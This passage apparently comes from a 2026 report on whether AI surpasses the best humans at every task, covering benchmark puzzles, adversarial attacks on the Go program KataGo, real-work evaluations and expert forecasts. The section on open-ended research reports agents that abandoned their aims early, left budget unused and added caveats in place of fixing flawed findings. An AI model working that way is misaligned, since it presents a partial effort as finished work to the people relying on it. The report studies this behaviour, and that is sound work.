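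The strict family score wouldn't reverse this result. Passing a family requires answering every question in it correctly, so nobody can pass a larger share of families than the share of questions they get right on a single attempt. If the raters were as accurate on the variants as on the originals, they would average at most 90.8% on families, below Astra's 92.4%. They would reach 90.8% only if each rater's mistakes all fell in the same few families.

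By late 2026, the best model was probably ahead of the average rater on an exam designed to expose models' weaknesses, but not necessarily ahead of the best human. Most raters got each question right, so most of the human mistakes were probably slips rather than signs that the question was too hard. A careful person with enough time would probably score close to 100%, and a model could then at most tie.

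### Whether to walk to the car wash

In February 2026 Opper, an AI software company, asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Of these, 42 said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

Later polls by Opper had similar results. In the *AI Roundtable Poll*, 28 of 44 models chose walking, and in the *AI Roundtable Open Poll*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. These polls include small and old models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, so they are a poor guide to what the best models do.

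The short distance seems to cause the mistake. In another Opper poll, with the car wash 8,500 metres away, 44 of 46 models correctly chose driving. But Amazon's Nova Lite justified that answer by saying that the walk would take too much time and effort, without mentioning that the car has to be there. A test that scored only the answers would have given it full credit. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), a preprint on the question, found that distance influenced models' answers much more than the purpose of the trip did.

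Newer models sometimes do better. When Opper polled five models, GPT-4o chose to walk and the newer GPT-5.4 chose to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. But the anonymous site hardprompts reports that GPT-5.4 gave a generic answer about exercise and saving fuel, while Gemini 3.1 Pro immediately said to drive. GPT-5.4 may be inconsistent, or the two tests may have used different wording or settings.

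Only repeated runs can distinguish an occasional mistake from a consistent one. Opper's *10x run results* include at least one model that chose walking in all ten runs, so its mistake was not just bad luck.

Wording can matter on harder questions too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Their accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 in both law and ethics. The study attributes much of the drop to familiarity with the original wording, which is plausible, since it also judged that 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data. But rewording can also make a question less clear. If people also did worse on the reworded questions, memorisation would explain less of the drop.

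### Opponents that train against Go programs

More strangely, Go programs can fail at the task they do best. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to defeat it. KataGo didn't learn during these games, so the attacking program could keep trying strategies until one worked. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

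Even amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late to save the stones. People can learn the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

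Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who don't know the trick. A single rating can't represent this loop, because the highest-rated player should be the favourite against both of the others. Ratings such as Elo therefore measure strength against the usual opponents, and the highest-rated program in the world can still lose to an unusual opponent.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions that involve the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. Some of the defences worked against attacks that researchers already knew about, but none could withstand newly trained attackers:

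| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that involve the trap | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the reliable new attacks were other versions of the ring trap, so the programs had learned to avoid particular examples of it but not the trap in general.

Automatic scoring and plentiful practice were not enough to fix this flaw in Go, although they helped developers fix models' weaknesses in mathematics and should make Go one of the easiest places to fix such a flaw. This may be because a new attacker can adapt to each improved version of KataGo, while a mathematics benchmark stays the same as a model improves.

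### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

How capable a model seems also depends on how often it has to succeed. METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Tasks had to be about a tenth as long for the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

Extending METR's success curve to stricter standards gives a horizon of just under 2 minutes for 95% success and about 7 seconds for 99%. These figures are extrapolations, and they are probably too pessimistic because if one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model can't exceed 99%. But they illustrate how little we can learn from a 50% horizon about work that has to be right almost every time.

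An AI that often fails can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes and checking an AI's attempt takes 5. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and the person redoes the failures, each task takes 11 minutes on average (5 + 0.2 × 30). Even a 50% success rate gives an average of 20 minutes. But if checking takes as long as doing the task, the average at 80% is 36 minutes, which is longer than the person would take without the AI.

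Some work goes out without anyone checking it. A payroll office that makes 1,000 payments a month would get 200 wrong at 80% reliability, 10 at 99% and one at 99.9%. Most employees would be unhappy with even 10 wrong salaries a month, so a model could have an impressive time horizon at 80% reliability and still be nowhere near ready for the job.

### Lapses and blind spots

An AI can beat the best human on average and still sometimes fail where no competent person would. One reason to call it better than the best human anyway is that the best humans also make easy mistakes, so a rule that disqualified anyone who ever made one would leave no best human to compare AI with. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. Most club players would have seen it, but nobody concluded that those players were better than Kramnik.

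People also judge how absurd a mistake is by how easy they find the task. Two equal lines look different in length if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, even to someone who has measured them. A simple program that counted pixels would never make that mistake. People's abilities would look uneven too if tests were made up of tasks that are easy for machines.

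Error rates also fall as models improve, while people presumably make mistakes about as often as they always have. Even if today's AI makes absurd mistakes more often than the best human, a model several generations later might make them less often.

The argument that AI won't eventually exceed the best humans on every task rests on the difference between a one-off mistake and a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly. No opponent could make Kramnik repeat his mistake at will, but KataGo falls for the ring trap again and again. A person who lost that way would probably become suspicious after a few games, while a program with fixed parameters can't learn from a loss.

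A blind spot can also affect many users at once. If a thousand clinics use the same model to read scans, every copy may miss the same unusual tumour. Doctors also miss tumours, but they don't all miss the same ones, so a second opinion often helps.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, though, because nobody can erase a Go champion's memory after each game and play a million more to find a weakness. The best human players may have blind spots that nobody has had the chance to discover.

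A reasonable compromise is to count a failure against an AI only if the AI fails that way consistently and the best humans consistently don't. By this rule, Kramnik's oversight didn't make him worse than a club player, and a model that miscounts the mugs once in a thousand attempts isn't worse than a person. KataGo's losses do count, because the attacker that beats it loses to amateurs. KataGo is still better than any human at ordinary games, but it hasn't surpassed the best humans at beating every opponent that a good human can beat.

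Even with this rule, the answer depends on how finely one divides tasks. If every picture of coffee mugs is a separate task, one picture that Astra always gets wrong shows that it doesn't yet match the best human at everything. If counting objects in pictures is a single task, Astra could make a few consistent mistakes and still beat most people. To beat the best human, it would have to make fewer mistakes than someone who counts carefully twice.

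## Evaluations on real work and physical tasks

Exams and contests have fixed questions and marking rules, but work has to satisfy a manager or client. Researchers have begun to judge AI by that standard, and their findings differ widely. In one large study, models succeed at most tasks, while in a test on freelance projects the best model succeeds at about one in six.

### Short written tasks from thousands of jobs

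*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%, and collected one or two examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted every example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, giving over 60,000 ratings on more than 6,000 tasks. A 7 means a manager would accept the work without changes, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

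The study examined how AI improves. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from almost always failing at a narrow set of tasks to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they get somewhat better at nearly everything at once. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, announced in April 2026 that the evidence favoured the rising tide, and the July revision reaches the same conclusion.

The two patterns differ in how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all the models together:

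P(success) = S(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ *T*)

Here *T* is the time in minutes that a person needs for the task, and S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The formula gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. On a curve this flat, a better model gains a little at every task length, whereas on a steep curve most of the gain comes within a narrow range of lengths, so the model seems to master those tasks suddenly.

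METR's data on software tasks produce a curve about four times as steep. Mertens and colleagues found that neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in their own estimates of how long tasks take came close to explaining the difference. They think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, and a program with one bad line may not run. Job tasks are often open-ended, so a report may still be acceptable even if one paragraph is clumsy.

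Newer models were better by nearly the same amount at every task length. The curves for leading models from 2023 and 2024 and for those from 2025 are almost parallel, with slopes of −0.27 and −0.28. Larger models, by contrast, outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. This is good evidence that progress is broad, which the argument from past progress depends on. However, an average for a group of occupations could still hide individual tasks on which models never improve.

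The models also improved quickly. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks lasting from 5 minutes to 24 hours, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

### The projection for 2030

If that pace continues, models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the task's length. Mertens and colleagues regard this as a fast scenario, because computing power may not keep growing as it has.

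The projection assumes that models gain a fixed amount each year in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Success rose from 60% to 70% in 15 months, which raised the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.85, or about 0.35 a year. At that pace, success on 90-minute tasks would reach roughly 92% at the start of 2030 and just over 98% at the start of 2035. Mertens and colleagues similarly expect near-perfect rates by 2035, even when the work has to be as good as an average worker's.

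Once success rates are high, a fixed yearly gain in log-odds means that the failure rate halves about every two years but never reaches zero. Whether AI pulls ahead therefore depends on how often people fail. The ratings don't show this, because the workers rated only models' answers, not a colleague's attempt at the same task. A model with a 92% success rate would already be ahead if managers would send back 10% of human work, but well behind if they would send back 1%.

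The evidence for a comparison with the best humans is weaker still. Across all models, 27% of answers received the top rating of 9, and Mertens and colleagues project 78% to 91% by 2030. But a 9 only means that the answer was better than an average worker's, so a translator slightly above average and the best translator in the world would both get a 9.

The tasks also suit language models unusually well. The researchers screened them for possible time savings, put all the necessary information in the prompt and told models to answer in at most 700 words. The architecture and engineering tasks in the study take people 21 hours on average, and raters accepted 55% of the models' short written answers to them. In a real office, people might spend much of that time finding the information, opening the drawings and checking the result with someone else.

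### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which AI has to deliver whole projects. It uses 240 jobs from the freelance website Upwork, including floor plans, animations, product designs and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the average working time per job at 28.9 hours and the median at 11.5. The median price was $200.

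Each project comes with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the work that a paid freelancer delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. The baseline is therefore a competent professional, who is more skilled than an average person but much less skilled than the best designer or architect available.

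When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% less than eight months later. Evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

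Such a short record supports very different forecasts. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 83.9%. If it fell by the same proportion over the next eight months, the best agent would succeed on about 28% of projects. If instead the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) rose about 7.5-fold again, the agent would succeed on about 59%. New releases also don't always improve on older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, lower than much older systems.

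The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which would have been far cheaper. The judges ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it delivered had flaws. To notice the flaws, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current AI does badly.

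### Assignments from working professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, also compares AI's work with that of professionals. Its tasks cover 44 occupations and take people hours or days. Industry experts supplied the tasks, and other experts judge the results. OpenAI based its statement about expert quality, quoted near the beginning, on this evaluation.

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more kinds of work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The test has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The team published only about a tenth of them so that developers can't train on the rest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* quotes Yiyou Sun, one of the test's designers, as saying that they built it to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all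 jobs between 2026 and 2027.

A program, not a person, usually checks the AI's files against the expert's. Many tasks have a basic requirement the AI must meet to get any credit. For example, a plan for cutting a metal part scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, no matter how accurate the rest is.

The best combination, GPT-5.5 working in OpenAI's Codex software, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5, working in Claude Code, completed 22.0%. GPT-5.5 completed 38.1% of the easiest tasks, 22.7% of the middle group and none of the 38 hardest, though a few other combinations each solved one of the hardest tasks. These results predate the comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 mentioned earlier.

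A full pass is a demanding standard because an expert's finished project defines what counts as correct. GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available credit on the easiest tasks but fully passed only 38.1% of them, so many of its failures were partly right. Another professional in the same field might not pass every task either. Results on the hardest group are near zero partly because Sun and colleagues use that group for the workflows that leave the most room for improvement.

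The software around a model can make progress between generations look large or tiny. In Codex, the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the share of completed tasks from 7.2% to 24.0%. In another program, OpenClaw, the same upgrade raised it from 20.5% to 21.1%. GPT-5.4 could apparently do much of the work already with different tools, so the Codex results alone would exaggerate how much AI's ability to do professional work improved in one generation.

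### Why the results disagree

| Test | What AI has to deliver | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Up to 700 words of text | Acceptable to a manager without changes | About 70% on 90-minute tasks, late 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 16.1%, mid-2026 |
| GDPval | Finished work from 44 occupations | Expert comparison with a professional's work | "Approaching" expert quality, according to OpenAI |
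| Agents' Last Exam | Files, often made with specialist software | Full marks against an expert's project | 24.0%, mid-2026 |

Stricter standards and longer projects explain only part of the difference. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve for how often models' answers are at least as good as an average worker's. It puts the log-odds of success at 0.57 − 0.26 × log₁₀ *T*, where *T* is the task's length in minutes. For a task of 28.9 hours, the average length in the Remote Labor Index, the curve predicts a success rate of about 43% across all 41 models, including weak ones. Yet in October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of actual freelance projects.

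Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the kind of work. The MIT tasks require only text and include all the information needed. A freelance project may involve a scanned plan, a dozen photographs and 3D design software, and the client wants a file that works. For a bathroom renovation, a model may write an excellent description but be unable to produce the drawing.

Failures in Agents' Last Exam support this explanation. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the proper software. Scores also varied widely by field. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored high in computational mathematics, but earned about half the available credit in business and law and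 less than a quarter in education.

People who rate a page of written advice may miss an error that would become obvious once someone followed it, just as the flaws in GPT-5.5's building weren't visible in its picture. If so, the MIT study overstates how much of the work is usable, at least for tasks whose results people would normally test before accepting them.

These studies can all be right despite their differences. A lot of paid work consists of short pieces of writing, and AI seems to be improving quickly at most of it. But the claim about every task also covers the projects, and a high score on the written parts of a job is weak evidence that AI can do the whole job.

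### Replacing Epoch's own staff

The newest test of this kind comes from Epoch AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that the organisation does regularly and judged the results by the same standards as an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

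Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying 65% of the grading criteria on average. This score gives partial credit, and failing the other 35% can make the whole piece of work useless. For example, an article with good graphics and clear prose is unpublishable if its main number is wrong.

Epoch then repeated the exercise with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. The two newer models have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even the most capable models by that measure can't yet do the everyday work of one small research organisation to that standard.

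Eleven tasks from a single employer are a narrow sample. Epoch's staff also know exactly what they want from work they do every week, so a new human employee might fall short on the first attempt too. But the comparison is with ordinary competent employees, so a model would have to improve considerably beyond this standard to surpass the best person at each task.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

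AI companies can study how their own staff use AI at work. Such studies matter more than those of most other workplaces, because AI that does research may speed up its own improvement.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the same report says that between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

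The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's introduction gives the highest and lowest rates in the table below, and the rate for launching training runs. The other rates come from Udinmwen (2026), *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

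| Type of work | Done without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents therefore failed on three-quarters of the tasks at the bottom of the table, which involve inference code, the software that produces a model's answers. This is surprising if models do best where a program can check their work, because code is much easier to test than an answer to a colleague's question. The inference tasks may be harder than the others. Watching a training run mostly means noticing when something goes wrong, while inference code has to be correct and very fast on a large, complicated system.

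The overall rise doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, the agents would succeed 52% of the time at the rates in the table. If researchers learned from experience and made monitoring 80% of what they delegate, the same model would succeed 68% of the time. Changes in delegation could also lower the success rate, because people may trust a better model with harder work.

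OpenAI's September figures relied on an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The figures warrant some caution because AI judges greatly overrated freelance projects. But checking whether a program ran is easier than judging whether a client would like a ring design.

OpenAI also asked its staff how useful agents were. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had help from a 2024 model. This question compares AI with a person more directly than the success rates do, but researchers could prefer the model even if it weren't better than the engineer at everything. It could be much faster at most tasks and leave the rest to them.

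Ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its main ideas. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, and one said Codex had identified key insights. Researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and sometimes produced poor work that needed close checking. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for much longer.

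### Time horizons on messy work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% time horizons for real work. His estimates are about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

These horizons are far shorter than forecasts based on benchmark scores. Naam estimates that such a forecast would give a horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's real one. Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure human working time, since a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR uses for comparison. Even if divided by ten, the benchmark horizons would be more than three times too long.

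The MIT study found similarly short horizons at this level of reliability. Up to late 2025, the leading models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes. The tasks are very different and the models are a year apart, but both results suggest that AI still does real work much less reliably than its benchmark results imply.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the best-known forecasts predict. Four months is a short period, and his adjustments are uncertain. But if the gap keeps widening, extending benchmark trends will give dates that are too early by a growing margin.

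### Two research papers

OpenAI's figures cover research tasks that someone has already defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of whether agents could answer a whole research question. The Princeton-led team took the questions behind two unpublished papers, which models could not have seen in training or found online. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to review the results.

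The authors rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with more than half their budget unspent. When an automated review pointed out problems, they added caveats to their findings instead of looking for a better approach.

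The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions, and two papers are too few to give a meaningful success rate. But the agents' behaviour is informative, because these weren't failures of knowledge or calculation. The agents didn't try something else after a bad result, as a good researcher would on the second day of a six-day project.

### Physical work

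None of these tests includes physical labour. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require it, Agents' Last Exam covers only industries whose main work is digital, and Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks.

In the MIT study, raters accepted 69.0% of models' answers in installation, maintenance and repair, the highest rate for any group of occupations, and 49.8% in law, the lowest. These results don't show that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers, because the study tested only the parts of a mechanic's job that a language model can help with in writing, such as explaining how to replace a gearbox, and not the physical work of replacing it.

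Machines have long beaten the best humans at particular physical tasks. A crane can lift more than any weightlifter, but it works in a place people have prepared for it, and an operator decides what to lift. A person clearing a kitchen handles wet glasses, soft bread and a drawer that sticks, often without having seen any of them before.

General-purpose robots are still poor at housework. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that robots complete 12% of household tasks. Most healthy adults can do ordinary housework, so on many of these tasks robots do not yet match an average person, let alone the best one.

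Robots may improve quickly, but progress on written tasks is a poor guide to their rate of improvement. If their failure rate halved every two and a half years, about the pace found in the MIT study, it would fall from 88% to 5.5% in ten years. Self-driving cars, described earlier, have improved more slowly, which suggests that physical skills could take longer.

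## Expert surveys and forecasting models

No test covers every human task, so any date for AI beating people at all of them is a forecast. Published dates range from the late 2020s to after 2100. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because the survey and forecasting questions differ in how many of the hardest tasks they include.

### Every task or every occupation

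AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude the inherent advantages of being human, such as being accepted as a juror.

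*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey round, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecasts gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming workers at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for automating every occupation until 2116. The gap also appeared in 2016, when researchers put full automation of labor 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

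| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the latest survey round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the models discussed here existed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of invited researchers replied, giving 1,580 usable responses. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team sampled from.

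It is strange that the date for tasks comes before the date for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the survey about this problem. He asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for two human generations before it can take over every job.

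The survey's first question was about machines that do every task better than humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, instead describes it as being about machines that do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The earlier date would make sense if that had been the question.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that nobody had to reconcile the two dates partly because different people answered the two questions. That doesn't explain why the second group always gives the later date. The paper leaves the cause uncertain but suggests that the different definitions and framing may contribute.

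People asked about "every task" may picture short, separate pieces of work like those in a benchmark, while people asked about "every occupation" may picture the whole job of a surgeon or a primary-school teacher, including how its parts connect. If so, the later date is the more careful answer to both questions, because the people who gave it had the hardest cases in mind. Alternatively, people asked about occupations may imagine how slowly hospitals and schools change, even though the question is only about feasibility. In that case, the later date reflects expectations about society more than about AI. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, so 2042 is weak evidence of when researchers expect AI to exceed the best humans at the very last task.

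### The last tasks in a 2018 survey

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about what share of the tasks humans are paid to do could be automated. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to automate 60% in ten years. The median forecast for an even chance of automating 90% was 25 years away, and for 99% it was 50 years away.

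The respondents expected AI to take as long to go from 90% of tasks to 99% as it took to reach 90%. In their answers, the share of tasks left for people falls to 40% after 10 years, 10% after 25 and 1% after 50, halving about every seven and a half years. If that continued, AI would never finish an endless list of tasks. On a list of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, one would be left in about 2093.

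That is close to the 2098 date AI Impacts found for every occupation, but the match depends on the choice of 1,000 tasks. The dates for "nearly every task" and "every task" can be decades apart, even for people who expect steady progress.

### Definitions with lower and higher standards

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

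The definition covers every such occupation but does not require AI to beat the best person in any of them. If performance is normally distributed, the 90th-percentile threshold is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average professional. AI could meet the definition and still do worse than the top 5% of lawyers.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Together, the two figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the overall chance reaches 50% some years later.

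Metaculus has two questions about when AI will pass a list of specific tests. The first is about a "weakly general AI", which must pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and explore the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The second, about the "first general AI system", adds harder exams and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. In late July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Neither list comes close to covering every task, though the second forecast depends partly on physical skill because of the model car.

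The forecast closest to this report's question comes from Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor global risks. The median forecast for when an AI system will be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" was 2039, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | 2032 |
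| Sentinel | Be much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039, without a slowdown or catastrophe |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Beat workers at every task, at lower cost | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Beat workers at every occupation, at lower cost | 2098 |

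Sentinel's question sets a much higher standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but its forecast date is 11 years earlier. This is partly because Sentinel's forecast sets aside slowdowns and catastrophes, but the choice of respondents clearly matters as well as the question. Experts on the same panel also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey of the institute's experts, a quarter put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

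### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into steps and models how each speeds up the next, rather than asking for one date.

The first step is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Effective compute" combines computing power with gains in how efficiently developers use it. In the model, AI gets to the first step when effective compute reaches a certain level, and the hard part is choosing that level.

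The forecasters first based their forecast for an Automated Coder on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This personal judgement brought his forecast forward without any change in the measured trend.

By August the team preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2 and that an Automated Coder corresponds to about 20. He assumes the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

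The forecast date depends less on the starting uplift than on the assumption that the doubling time stays constant. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks its sample made the figure too low. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time moves the date to about spring 2030. The assumption of a constant doubling time rests largely on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimate their own productivity.

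When the three forecasters also included other methods and their own judgement in August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the date would fall after October 2070, so people using the same model can still disagree by decades about how slow progress might be.

The second step is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An SAR needs both coding skill and research taste, the judgement to choose experiments worth running. The model rates AI's research taste relative to that of human researchers. Once AI matches the median researcher, it still has to improve to the level of the best one.

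The gap between the median researcher and the best one is hard to measure even in people, because researchers work on different problems with different colleagues and budgets, and some of their results depend on luck. An AI that matches the median researcher has a short way to go if the best is only twice as good, but it could have much further to go if a few people are responsible for most important ideas.

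The next milestone after SAR is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which the project also defines by the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A superintelligent system must lead the best humans by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A weak skill matters more for some milestones than for others. A SAR could be very bad at counting eggs in a tray, because AI research rarely requires it. The same weakness would count against TED-AI, though the words "virtually all" in its definition allow some exceptions. None of the milestones requires physical skill. The model therefore does not predict when AI will exceed the best humans on every task, even if all its dates are right.

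### The forecasts of November 2026

These forecasts moved much earlier in November. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold.

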